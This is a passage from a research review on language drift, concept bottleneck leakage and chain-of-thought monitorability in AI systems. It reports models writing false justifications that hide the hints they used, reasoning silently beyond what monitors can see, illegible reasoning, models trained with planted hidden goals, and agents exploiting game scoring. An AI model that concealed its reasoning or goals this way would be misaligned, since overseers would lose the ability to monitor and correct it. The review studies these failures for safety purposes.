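They prove that this works in a very simple case. The instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends "push red" or "push blue". The executor then pushes a button. In the first game, red is right for a triangle and blue for a square. Let θ_I be the probability that the instructor sends the message that names the right button, and θ_E the probability that the executor pushes the button named. The pair succeeds if both probabilities lead to the ordinary outcome, or if two reversals cancel out:

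J = θ_I θ_E + (1 − θ_I)(1 − θ_E)

Up to a constant factor, training changes θ_I at the rate θ_E − ½ and θ_E at the rate θ_I − ½. Suppose the executor starts at 0.6, so it usually follows the ordinary meaning of the words, while the instructor starts at 0.3, so it usually sends the wrong instruction. At first, training moves the instructor towards ordinary usage, but it moves the executor away from it twice as fast. They end up with a reversed code in which "push red" means "push blue". Jacob and colleagues show that this happens whenever θ_I + θ_E starts below 1.

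Training can also include a second game, in which blue is right for a triangle and red for a square. Its instructor starts with the same habits as the first, so it also tends to say "push blue" when it sees a triangle. Because of that habit, the executor earns reward for reversing the words in the first game and for obeying them in the second. The two pressures cancel at first. The executor still obeys the words 60% of the time, so both instructors learn to use them in the ordinary way, and the executor then obeys them more consistently.

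More generally, a private code forms easily when the executor only has to fit one instructor's habits in one task. With several tasks, the instructors' habits conflict, while the original meanings of the words remain useful in all of them. But a code that reverses the meanings of the words in every game would still earn full reward. Multitask training avoids that code here because the executor is more likely than not to interpret the words correctly at the start, and the instructors start alike. The proof does not cover more complex agents.

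Jacob and colleagues tested the idea in MiniRTS, a strategy game in which players build armies. The agents first learned from 5,392 games in which one person wrote instructions and another carried them out. The instructor agent could choose only from the 500 most common human instructions, so its messages remained well-formed and only their use could change.

| | One game | Three games |
|---|---|---|
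| Wins with the instructor it trained with | 65.7% | 76.5% |
| Wins with an instructor that imitates people | 48.4% | 60.7% |
| Wrong units built, summed over unit types | 2.98 | 1.98 |

An executor that relies on a private code should do worse with an instructor that does not know it. The multitask executor won more games with the unfamiliar instructor, but it was also stronger to begin with, and both executors' win rates fell by about 16 or 17 percentage points when the instructor changed. The last row gives more direct evidence by adding up, over the types of unit, the probability that an executor told to build one type will build another. Multitask training reduced this total by a third. Some of the remaining errors may be ordinary mistakes rather than drift, but the researchers do not give the total for the executor before reinforcement learning, which would help separate the two.

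The errors also suggest that words drift more when misreading them helps the executor win. The executor was especially likely to build spearmen when told to build swordsmen. Spearmen are slightly stronger overall in this game, so an executor that misreads the instruction wins more often, and training reinforces the mistake.

### Messages compared with bottleneck variables

A speaker corresponds to a concept encoder and a listener to a task predictor. In both settings the task rewards only success, so the intermediate values keep their human meaning only if something fixed ties them to human usage. This is usually the concept labels for bottleneck variables, and for messages it has been human text, a language model, an image model, or a frozen speaker or listener. The training objectives can also be nearly identical, since training on both the task and human text minimises the task loss plus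 a weighted supervised loss, as joint training does, with the weight corresponding to λ.

Each of these anchors constrains only what it measures. A fluent sentence about the wrong subject can still earn a high fluency reward, and a variable that carries extra information can still have a low concept loss. The human text in the translation game was also a weaker anchor than most concept labels, because it came from TED talks while the task used captions. Concept labels usually describe the same images that the task uses.

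Using two agents instead of one model matters less than it might seem. *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning* (2019) treats the two halves of a single network as a speaker and a listener, with a string of binary values between them. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) puts concept bottlenecks inside agents that act together, and tests for leakage by replacing the bottleneck variables with their true values. Separate agents do make one test easier, because a person can replace the listener. The nearest equivalent for a bottleneck model is a task predictor trained only on true labels.

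The difference between sentences and single values matters more. An English sentence can express nearly everything needed to translate a caption into German, so keeping the message faithful need not reduce accuracy, and in the translation game the constraints improved it. When a list of concepts is incomplete, removing leakage lowers accuracy. The hat example is closer to the incomplete list, because the speaker had only a few human captions to choose from and the one it chose did not distinguish the scenes, so a private meaning helped.

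Words are discrete, like hard variables, so a speaker can hide information only in its choice of words, such as which of two true sentences it uses, and not in the decimals of a probability. Checking each sentence's accuracy would miss this. A swap such as "punk" for "child" is easier to catch, and in a bottleneck model with labels it would show up as low concept accuracy.

Researchers now cite these experiments as precedents for larger systems. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites Lee and colleagues for the lesson that readable messages do not automatically stay readable when agents train for joint performance. Sullivan and Koller treat the shifting word meanings in such games as a precursor of drift in the reasoning of current language models.

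## Reasoning text trained by reinforcement learning

A language model that reasons before it answers is a little like the speaker and listener of the translation game combined in one network. It writes a chain of thought, then writes an answer based on both the question and that text. The chain of thought is not a true bottleneck, because information can go from the question to the answer without passing through it.

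Developers now train such models largely by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In its simplest form, a program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

### What the reward leaves out

Let x be the question, z the chain of thought and y the correct answer, and let π stand for the model's probabilities. The expected reward on a question is the probability of the correct answer, summed over every chain of thought the model might write:

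π(y | x) = Σ_z π(z | x) · π(y | x, z)

The first factor is the probability of writing z, and the second is the probability of answering correctly after it. Training raises the sum, so the wording of z matters only through its effect on the answer. Two chains of thought that lead to the right answer equally often have the same expected reward, even if one is clear English and the other is gibberish. This corresponds to joint training with λ = 0.

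Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, by contrast, raises the probability of each word in the written reasoning as well as that of the answer. The worked solutions serve the same role as concept labels in a bottleneck model.

Reasoning text under RLVR has some ties to ordinary usage, because the model starts from human language and common training recipes penalise it for moving far from its starting point. But pressure on the answer can affect the reasoning, because the same network writes both. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists this among several reasons why reasoning text may come to reveal less, and adds one of its own, a reward that measures the wrong thing.

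### Drift as a distance from human language

Sullivan and Koller define language drift by comparing the model with P, the probabilities with which people would write each combination of reasoning and answer. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over questions:

LD(π) = E_x [ Σ_(z,y) P(z, y | x) · ln( P(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x) ) ]

This quantity measures how much less probable the model makes human reasoning and answers than people do, on a logarithmic scale, averaged over what people would write. It is 0 when the model's probabilities match people's exactly. Nobody can compute P, the distribution of what people would write, but the theorems require only that it exist and stay fixed.

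The measure is a poor guide to how readable a model's text is. Because of the direction of the comparison, it rises steeply when a model stops writing things that people would write, but much less when the model starts writing things that they wouldn't. Suppose people solve a problem in two ways, equally often. A model that uses the first way 99.9% of the time has a drift of 2.8, although every sentence it writes is ordinary, whereas a model that matches people half the time and writes gibberish the other half has a drift of only 0.7.

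### What the theorems prove

Sullivan and Koller's first theorem is that RLVR puts no upper limit on drift. They count any sequence of models as an RLVR run if the expected reward never falls. Their proof blends the starting model with growing proportions of a hypothetical model that always gives the best answer, but only after the least human-like text available. The reward never drops below its starting value, while the drift grows without bound.

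The second theorem shows that drift does have a finite upper bound under supervised fine-tuning. It defines a run as any sequence of models whose fit to the training text never ends up worse than before. Such a model cannot give a vanishing probability to text in its training data, and the theorem assumes that the data give some probability to everything people might write. The bound depends on how far the training text is from human usage and how well the starting model fitted that text. It could be high, and Sullivan and Koller point out that a particular supervised run might drift further than a particular RLVR run.

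Both theorems describe what the objectives permit. Real training is unlikely to produce the blends in the first proof, and Sullivan and Koller cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model. Their version of RLVR also has no penalty for moving away from that model.

The third theorem makes the stronger claim that loosening any limit on drift allows a higher expected reward. The proof starts from the best possible model, which always gives the answer most likely to be correct. People sometimes give other answers, so this model assigns probability 0 to things that people write, which makes its drift infinite. Any model with finite drift therefore earns a lower expected reward than the best model, and mixing in a little of the best model raises that reward. Sullivan and Koller take this to suggest that developers training on frontier tasks cannot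 make reasoning easier to monitor without losing performance.

### Whether the third theorem concerns language

The infinite drift in that proof comes from the answers. A KL divergence over reasoning and answers is the sum of a term for the reasoning and a term for the answer given the reasoning, and the answer term can grow while the reasoning term stays at 0.

For example, suppose a model writes exactly the reasoning that people write. After that reasoning, people answer correctly 90% of the time. The table shows the drift if the model answers correctly more often than people do.

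| Model's accuracy after the same reasoning | Drift |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0 |
| 99.9% | 0.37 |
| 99.9999% | 1.06 |

The drift grows without limit as the error rate falls, even though the wording of the reasoning has not changed. Most people would say that the model had become more careful.

Sullivan and Koller grant that the drift can lie entirely in the answers, but argue that this still counts as language drift because the model then interprets the same text differently. They imagine a task so hard that people's reasoning about it is mostly wrong. If a model kept writing that faulty reasoning but followed it with correct answers, the words could no longer have their ordinary meaning for the model. This would be the same fault as a task predictor misusing accurate concepts.

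The reply holds for that case, but the theorem applies to every task that meets its assumptions, including tasks where people reason correctly and make a mistake only at the end. The reply also leaves out another way to solve the hard problem, which is to write a new, correct argument in plain English. Drift would be high because people seldom write that argument, but a person could still read and check it. The definition of drift counts new ideas and new language together, so a theorem about total drift cannot show that readable language reduces performance.

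Sullivan and Koller also acknowledge that they have not established how steeply reward depends on drift, so the size of any loss from limiting drift is unknown, and that minimal drift may be enough for some tasks. They have not yet tested the theorem in an experiment. The closest evidence is mixed. In the translation game, keeping the English close to human usage improved the German, but a large reasoning model described below lost some performance when its developers discouraged it from mixing languages.

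### Three small models and school arithmetic

Sullivan and Koller tested whether RLVR produces more drift than supervised fine-tuning. They hypothesised that this depends on whether the model can already do the task. If it can do the task some of the time, training may only need to make it do so more reliably, which they call behaviour sharpening. If the task is new to the model, it has to discover new behaviour, and they expected new and odd uses of language to accompany that discovery.

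They used GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems with worked solutions, and a Llama, a Gemma and a Qwen model, each with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They trained each model by both methods, with five random seeds per method, for 30 runs in total.

The legibility test measured how well three other small models could guess the original model's final answer, whether or not it was correct, from part of its chain of thought and without the question. Each chain was cut off at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length. In a second version, the readers were the other four runs of the same model, trained by the same method.

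| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training, last answer | 2% | 1% | 20% |
| Accuracy before training, first answer | 6% | 2% | 41% |
| Accuracy after RLVR | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after supervised fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility to outside models, RLVR minus supervised | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Legibility to the other runs, RLVR minus supervised | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |

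The legibility figures are areas under a curve across the ten cut-off points, not percentage points, so their signs are easier to interpret than their sizes.

The untrained models often kept writing further questions and answers after they had answered. The scoring program took the last answer, which is why the table has two rows for accuracy before training. Qwen already solved many problems but then kept writing, and roughly two thirds of its improvement under RLVR came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had little existing skill to improve. As the hypothesis predicts, their reasoning became harder for outside models to follow than that of their supervised counterparts, while Qwen's did not.

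Differences in accuracy do not explain the gap. When Sullivan and Koller compared runs at matched accuracy, the figures were −0.28 for Llama, −0.18 for Gemma and +0.01 for Qwen. They also checked that the models were using their chains of thought. In the runs trained by RLVR, replacing a chain of thought with one of similar length from another question lowered the probability of the original answer by around 0.6 for Llama, 0.4 for Gemma and 0.9 for Qwen.

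The results do not yet establish the hypothesis. Qwen is the only exception among three models, and it differs from the other two in more than its prior skill. The table also compares two trained models with each other rather than with the model they both started from. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate the tidy solutions in GSM8K, and the readers' own training data may well have included text in that style. Some of the gap could therefore come from supervised text becoming easier to follow. The readers also had at most a billion parameters, so they may have failed on passages that a person would understand.

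Sullivan and Koller conclude from the last row that separate RLVR runs of Llama and Gemma drifted in different directions, which would make it unsafe to rely on one model to interpret another with the same training. The figures fit that conclusion, but it is unsurprising that supervised runs can interpret one another, because they all imitated the same solutions. If the RLVR runs did drift apart, shared pretraining does not always lead to shared usage, although it mostly did for the bird encoders.

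The sample texts include an example of drift at this scale. One question says that Lily made 50 friends and Amy made 20 more than Lily, and asks how many they made together. A Gemma model trained by RLVR correctly gives Amy 70 friends, then writes that "Lily's total friends" is 50 + 50 = 100, and adds 20 to get 120. The sum and the answer are correct, but Lily made only 50 friends, so the phrase "Lily's total friends" has become a label for a running subtotal.

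Such examples should be read with caution because these are weak models that also make plain mistakes. A supervised Gemma run reached a correct answer of 5 through the line "15 − 15 = 5". A single odd line cannot show whether a model has acquired a new usage or made an error that did not affect its answer. Evidence of a new usage would require a pattern, such as the repeated use of "punk" for "child" in the translation game.

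### The right box with the wrong name

*Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (Sun, Kao and colleagues, 2026) compares a model before and after reinforcement learning. The model receives a photograph from a head-mounted camera and a sentence such as "I need to sit down". It reasons about which object would help, then draws a box around that object and names it. The reward depends on the format of the response and on how much the box overlaps the correct one, but not on the reasoning or the name.

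The researchers trained a three-billion-parameter model on reasoning written by a larger model, then gave it 500 steps of reinforcement learning. They tested it on the same 10,000 cases before and after those steps.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct box | 61.36% | 62.73% |
| Correct box, wrong category | 4.01% | 4.98% |
| Wrong category, as a share of correct boxes | 6.54% | 7.94% |

Sun and colleagues call a correct box with a wrong category "thinking drift". In 229 cases it appeared only after reinforcement learning, and in 132 only before, a difference far too large to be chance variation between images. The test does not measure variation between training runs, and the analysis covers one model. Training included a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but a penalty of that size did not prevent the increase.

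An important limitation is that the researchers scored the category label attached to the box, as a proxy for the object the reasoning had picked out, rather than the reasoning text itself. The prompt doesn't ask for a label, but the model supplies one because of its earlier supervised training. The researchers' examples suggest that label and reasoning often go together, as when a model trained on the box reward located a pair of scissors correctly but described a knife.

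Sun and colleagues emphasise that 15.8% of the 539 boxes that reinforcement learning newly corrected had a wrong category, 2.4 times the earlier rate among correct boxes. The model had got all of these boxes wrong before, so they probably show objects that are hard to identify, which likely explains some of the difference.

As a remedy, they add two rewards. The first, R_think, is the average probability the model gives to each token (a word or part of a word) of the correct answer after its own reasoning. The second is (overlap − 0.1) × R_think, which is large only when the reasoning supports the correct answer and the model's own box overlaps well with the target. Adding both rewards raised the share of correct categories from 83.7% to 86.6% for ordinary requests and from 71.5% to 75.0% for unusual ones, compared with rewarding only the box and format.

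Based on the published scores, the share of test cases with a correct box but the wrong category under the new rewards fell from 6.0% after 100 training steps to about 5% after 500. The final share is no lower than the 4.98% in the table, which comes from a different training recipe.

R_think relies on the model in training to interpret the reasoning, so it has the same weakness as the communication games in which the listener learns along with the speaker. The reward would reinforce any misleading description that made the correct answer more probable.

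### Odd style and changed meaning in large models

Large models produce stranger text than the small ones, but the evidence about why is weaker because outside researchers seldom have the intermediate checkpoints needed to trace how the text changed during training.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning without supervised examples of reasoning, switched between English and Chinese within its chains of thought. Its developers reported in 2025 that discouraging this made the text more readable but lowered performance. Sullivan and Koller cite the result as consistent with their third theorem. A reader who knows both languages may still understand the text fully, and Sullivan and Koller note that it is unclear how far language mixing counts as drift, since bilingual people mix languages too.

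Much oddly styled text still has a recoverable meaning. Sullivan and Koller quote a sentence in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which is irritating to read but which they translate as "Only owners can merge". If a person or another model can reliably restate a passage in plain words, and the restatement matches what the model that wrote it does next, then only the style has drifted.

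Some passages cannot be restated in this way. The evaluation organisation METR found stretches of reasoning by OpenAI's GPT-5 that consist of fragments such as "Ear illusions", followed by an announcement of the final steps of some code. Jose (2025) found illegible passages inside otherwise sensible reasoning from several frontier models. Sullivan and Koller report that removing those passages considerably lowered performance, and conclude that the text is useful to the models and in that sense legible to them.

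The loss has other possible explanations. Removing a passage shortens the text, and a model can sometimes use extra words as time to compute, regardless of their meaning. Removal also leaves a gap that the model never encountered in training. A sharper experiment would replace each illegible passage with one of the same length from a different problem. If performance did not drop, the passage was only giving the model time to compute, but if it dropped as much as it does with removal, the particular words probably mattered. Sullivan and Koller did a similar swap with whole chains of thought in their small models.

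Text that people cannot read can still carry meaning for a language model. In a 2026 study that Sullivan and Koller describe, researchers prompted models to compress passages into a form illegible to people, and other models could still use the result with little loss. The study involved no training, so an unreadable passage does not by itself show that reinforcement learning has changed what words mean.

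A change in meaning is harder to notice than odd style or gibberish because the text can look normal. "Lily's total friends" reads as ordinary English, and so does a description of a knife paired with a box around some scissors. Finding such cases requires comparing a phrase's ordinary meaning with how the model uses it later. One way is to edit the phrase and see whether the answer changes as that meaning would suggest. This applies the intervention test for bottleneck variables to text.

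### Reasoning that models do not write down

Reasoning text can also mislead by leaving out steps that the model computes internally, even if every word keeps its usual meaning. Evidence from 2026 suggests that much of this omission comes from better pretraining rather than from rewards on final answers.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., OpenAI, 2026) examines how well models solve problems when they cannot write out their reasoning. This ability improves as the base model's perplexity falls, meaning that it predicts text better, and some architecture changes improve it further. The post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence for the same relationship and gives the looped transformer as an example of such a change. This design, reportedly used in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra,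 passes the model's internal state through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more computation before it produces each word.

*Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that safety researchers believed the model Astra was doing less of its reasoning in visible text.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation that tests frontier models before release, has since measured this ability by giving models mathematics problems without letting them write any working. Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way would take such a student about six minutes. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*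 (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

These results measure ability. A model that can solve a 40-minute problem silently might still write out its steps whenever it can, and OpenAI describes its own measures as imperfect proxies. But the results remove one reason to be confident that the text contains the model's reasoning. If a model could solve only trivial problems without writing, a correct answer to a hard problem would imply that most of the reasoning was in the text. That inference now fails for many more problems.

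In April 2025, Anthropic researchers tested how often models omit an influence on their answers from their written reasoning. They added hints to test questions and examined the cases where a hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). When the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often wrote false justifications instead of disclosing that they had used the hints.

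Some researchers do not accept a missing mention of the hint as proof that the text is unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava showed in 2026 that a hint can influence the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that did not mention the hint counted as faithful under other measures. Both models in the original experiment are also well behind current ones, so the percentages are weak evidence about reasoning text today.

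*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) argues that a model's written reasoning may not contain what a reader wants to know, even when the model needs that reasoning to reach the answer. The paper separates questions about process, such as whether the model used a certain theorem, from questions about influence, meaning why it gave the answer it did. A chain of thought can show every step of a calculation and still omit the reason for choosing that calculation, which matters most for inferring a system's goals. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) adds that training a model to follow harmless style instructions can also make its reasoning text less revealing.

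Reasoning text can fail in many ways, and the remedy depends on which failure occurred. A penalty on unusual language might correct odd style, but it would not fix fluent text whose meaning has changed or supply missing reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes a chain of five conditions for useful reasoning text, each with its own indicator. One failure can set off several indicators, so the paper suggests looking for the earliest condition that failed.

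A more general remedy is to reward the connection between the text and the answer. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) adds a final training stage that rewards mutual information between a model's chain of thought and its output. The method needs no labels and no monitor. It improved monitoring in three models whose reasoning other training had made less revealing, in one case by compressing it. In models without such damage, the reasoning became more relevant to the final answer, and monitors could better predict unsafe responses.

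A reward based on mutual information encourages a model to put its reasoning into the text, but it does not depend on what words ordinarily mean. If the model consistently writes "punk" for every child, its messages are exactly as informative as if it wrote "child". Keeping the text in ordinary language still depends on the usage the model learned in pretraining, or on a separate comparison with human usage.

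## What drift implies for reading a system's goals

If a model's recommendations rise and fall with a variable named "benefit to patient", a person may conclude that the model aims to benefit patients. The general inference is that a system pursues G because a variable named G drives its output. "Pursues" can mean only that the system's choices depend on its estimate of G, including when G conflicts with things that usually accompany it. Even this modest conclusion needs four premises.

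| Premise | What breaks it | What tests it |
|---|---|---|
| The variable tracks G where G and its rivals come apart | The variable tracks something that usually coincides with G | Cases in which G and the rival differ; edited inputs |
| The variable carries nothing else that the output uses | Leakage | Comparing the variable with its true label as a predictor of the output |
| The task predictor uses the variable as named | Misuse of an accurate variable | Overwriting the variable; giving the predictor true labels in unfamiliar combinations |
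| No other path reaches the output | A side channel, or leakage in other named variables | Replacing the side channel with average values; overwriting the other variables |

The last premise can fail even if the variable named G has not drifted. Some designers build a side channel on purpose, as in the hybrid model with 500 free units. Even in a strict bottleneck, the other named variables also feed the output, so a variable named "length of stay" could carry information about revenue while "benefit to patient" stays accurate.

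One premise can hold while the others fail. Bortolotti and colleagues trained models on a digit task with one kind of digit pair missing from the training data. A model trained without concept labels had an F1 score of 0.01 on the missing kind. Training the task predictor on the true concept values, which should teach it to use the concepts properly, left the score at 0.01 because the encoder still supplied the wrong concepts. The score was high only when concept labels and this extra training were used together.

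The premise about use clearly failed in one of the encoder-swapping experiments. With λ = 0.01, the models of Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez classified coloured shapes almost perfectly from their own variables. When the researchers gave the same task predictors the true concept labels instead, accuracy was 23.3%, little better than guessing. The variables' names were therefore almost no guide to how those predictors used their inputs.

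### A variable named "benefit to patient"

In a hypothetical example, a hospital trains a concept bottleneck model on past decisions about whether to offer a treatment. The doctors who made those decisions considered the patient's benefit, but revenue also influenced them. Reviewers have labelled each case for benefit, and the model has a concept variable named "benefit" but none for revenue. The hospital trains the encoder and task predictor jointly, then tests the model on 1,000 new cases.

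Benefit and revenue give the same answer in 950 cases, and the variable matches it. In the other 50 they conflict, and the variable matches revenue in 40 (80%) and benefit in 10. It therefore matches the panel in 960 cases, a concept accuracy of 96%, but matches revenue in 990.

Concept accuracy could hardly have revealed this when conflicts were rare. If conflicts make up a fraction q of cases, and the variable follows the rival in a fraction r of those and makes no other errors, its accuracy is 1 − qr. With q = 0.05, even a variable that computed only revenue would score 95%. If a new payment scheme at the hospital raised q from 0.05 to 0.3 and r stayed at 0.8, accuracy would fall from 96% to 76%.

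The location of the errors is more informative than their number. If the 40 errors were random slips, about two would fall among the 50 conflicts, but here all 40 do. To discover this pattern, someone has to suspect that revenue is involved, record it for each case and sort the errors by it. A reviewer who checked 100 random cases would expect about five conflicts and four errors, and could easily attribute the errors to noise.

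Joint training can produce this pattern without any unusual assumptions. Suppose that the recorded decisions followed revenue in every conflict, and that the task predictor passes the variable straight through as its probability of treatment. Let p be the probability that the variable gives, in a conflict, to the answer that revenue favours. The joint loss for that case is

−ln p − λ ln(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.5, p is 0.67, so the variable takes revenue's side whenever the encoder can detect the conflict. An encoder that sometimes fails to detect it would follow revenue in most conflicts but not all.

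With λ = 2, p is 0.33 and the variable matches the patient's interest. Concept accuracy could then be 100%, but the variable would still be less certain in conflicts than elsewhere. A more flexible task predictor could learn that an uncertain value means a conflict and choose the answer that favors revenue. A higher λ might therefore replace a variable that tracks the wrong thing with one that leaks information about conflicts, without changing the decisions.

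If someone overwrites the variable with the panel's label in all 1,000 cases, in the version where the predictor follows the variable, the recommendation changes in 40 cases. The model's agreement with the recorded decisions falls from 99% to 95%, which looks like the damage that corrections do to leaky models. But when the answers are judged by the patients' benefit, the share that are right rises from 96% to 100%. The test confirms that the output depends on the variable, but whether the correction counts as harm or repair depends on which decisions the hospital considers right.

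A leakage score would also give a warning here. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally common, and the conflicts and errors divide evenly between them. The panel's label then provides 0.71 bits of information about the recorded decisions, and the variable provides 0.92. The concepts-task leakage score is the difference, 0.21 bits. It shows that the variable contains information beyond its label that helps predict the decisions, but not that this information is about revenue.

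### Agents whose concepts could not drift

The best-known case of a bottleneck exposing a misdirected agent comes from a video game. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) describes agents for nine Atari games that choose actions in stages. An extractor lists the objects on the screen with properties such as position and size, and fixed functions compute relations between them, such as distances and speeds. A small neural network learns by reinforcement learning to choose actions from these values. The researchers then convert the network into a decision tree that a person can follow.

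In Pong, where each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, the tree compared the vertical positions of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a slight delay, so the correlation between the vertical positions of its paddle and the ball is above 99%. To check whether the agent relied on the opponent's paddle, the researchers made the opponent invisible but left it playing. The agent's score fell to about the level of random play.

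Ordinary deep learning agents failed in the same way, even though maps of which pixels mattered to them had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested sensible play. When the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained, the new agent could play both versions.

The result shows that named variables can reveal what an agent relies on, but it does not test drift. Delfosse and colleagues fixed the concepts before they trained the policy, and took the objects' properties from the game's memory instead of learning to detect them, so training could not change what "the opponent's vertical position" meant. This setup almost guaranteed three of the four premises. Only the policy's use of the accurate variables was in doubt.

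They also tried imperfect detection, with 5% of objects missed and random errors in position. Agents that kept the neural network learned about equally well in every game but one. Random errors are a poor substitute for drift, though, because they don't push a variable towards whatever would raise the reward.

A cue is also different from a goal. The Pong agent used the opponent's paddle to predict the ball, and throughout training its reward came from winning points. The agent's reliance on this cue explained why it failed without it, but the agent was not pursuing the paddle in any ordinary sense.

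Another game, Kangaroo, offers something closer to an example of a misdirected goal. The player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a young kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Unguided agents scored well without finishing the level. An extra reward for getting closer to the young kangaroo corrected this. The fault was in the game's scoring, and anyone could have seen the problem by watching the agent play.

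### Agents with learned concepts

The closest case with jointly trained variables is in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*. Its agents estimate concepts such as a teammate's position and choose actions from those estimates alone. Training minimises the reinforcement learning loss plus 0.1 times the concept loss. The thesis then overwrites chosen variables and measures the change in reward.

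In a cooking game, two agents must bring tomatoes to a pot and deliver soup. Some pairs divided the work, and overwriting each agent's variables about its teammate made their reward collapse. Other pairs worked independently on opposite sides of the kitchen, and the same intervention made no difference. Overwriting an agent's variables about itself exposed "lazy" agents, because the team did no worse when they lost this information.

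When variables were overwritten one at a time, only the one for the teammate's orientation mattered among the pairs that coordinated. New agents trained without that concept relied instead on whether the teammate was carrying soup. The thesis concludes that the agents had settled on a narrow convention, but joint training may instead have packed other useful information into whichever variable was convenient.

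Replacing a variable with a constant cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it removes both the named content and any leaked content. Replacing it with its true value would be a better test, because that would remove only the leaked content. Either way, the experiments can show that an agent's behaviour depends on information stored under a name, but inferring a goal from that would require the further premises.

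In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) measured how much of an output comes from the concepts that apply to a situation. One task is to steer a simulated aircraft behind another, with four manoeuvres as the concepts: lead pursuit, lag pursuit, climb and dive. Exactly two apply at any moment, so the display of concepts resembles a description of what the pilot is doing.

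Researchers compared matched situations that differed in one manoeuvre, copied groups of variables from one situation into the other, and measured how much the steering command changed. Variables for manoeuvres that are not under way should contribute almost nothing. In an earlier design, which represents each manoeuvre with a single number, the variables identified the type of pursuit with 91.2% accuracy and the choice of climb or dive with 98.2%. But the variables for the two manoeuvres under way accounted for only 50.0% of the effect on the command, the share expected if all four variables contributed equally. A display based on these variables would therefore have identified a climb correctly nearly every time, but would have poorly explained why the aircraft moved as it did.

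The paper's new design, which trains each concept's effect on the output to match its label, raised the figure to 94.5%. It was sensitive to label errors. In separate runs, corrupting 10% of the labels lowered the share from 97.3% to 71.6%, while concept accuracy hardly changed.

A simpler version of the test, run on bird photographs, set each variable to "absent" in turn. In an ordinary concept bottleneck model with 97.7% concept accuracy, 58.4% of the resulting change came from features already labelled absent. The predictor's learned use of leftover probabilities or the encoder's mistakes could explain this, so the figure does not measure misuse by the predictor alone.

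These explanations also describe a copy of the original policy. Rountree and colleagues freeze the policy's main network and train a new concept layer and output layer to imitate its actions. On a driving task, the new design's imitation error was 0.042, compared with 0.0015 for the earlier one, although both could drive the track. Anyone who uses the explanations to infer the original policy's goals has to assume that the copy shares them.

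### Reward models and planted goals

Reward models are a natural place to look for goals, because developers use their scores to train language models. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, built one that scores a response on ten concepts, including helpfulness, honesty, safety and verbosity. For a prompt x and response y, the reward is

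r(x, y) = w(x) · c(x, y),

where c lists the ten concept scores and w gives their weights, which depend on the prompt. A person can read off how much honesty contributed to a response's reward, provided that the variable named "honesty" represents honesty.

The model learned the concept scores and the reward jointly, with equal weight on the two losses. The concept labels came from a judge based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, so "honesty" means at best what that judge marks as honest. Collecting the most informative labels made concept accuracy rise faster than choosing labels at random, but accuracy at predicting which response people would prefer stayed about the same. Two such models can therefore predict preferences equally well even if one has a less accurate "honesty" variable.

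Laguna and colleagues report only those two kinds of accuracy. A more direct test would select pairs in which the more honest response is also less helpful or shorter, and check which response the "honesty" variable favours.

It is easiest to test whether a method can find a hidden goal when researchers have planted the goal themselves. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this with ordinary language models, training 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. An investigator model, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each version and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

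With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tool, which used another model to write many openings for the target to complete, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret, provided little benefit. A stronger investigator might do better with any of these tools. Some tools produced relevant evidence that the investigator ignored or misread. Named variables carry the same risk.

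These models have no named bottleneck, so the success rates are weak evidence about how well goals can be read from one. The planted behaviours may also be easier to find than goals that arise in ordinary training. Models trained on documents describing their behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on examples of it, so success depends partly on how researchers plant the behaviour.

No study appears to have planted a goal in a system and then tried to read it from jointly trained bottleneck variables. The Atari agents had fixed concepts, the cooking agents and the reward model had no planted goal, and the audited language models had no bottleneck. The case against reading goals from such variables therefore rests on other tasks in which individual premises of the inference failed. No experiment has measured how often the whole inference fails.

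### How far the replies reach

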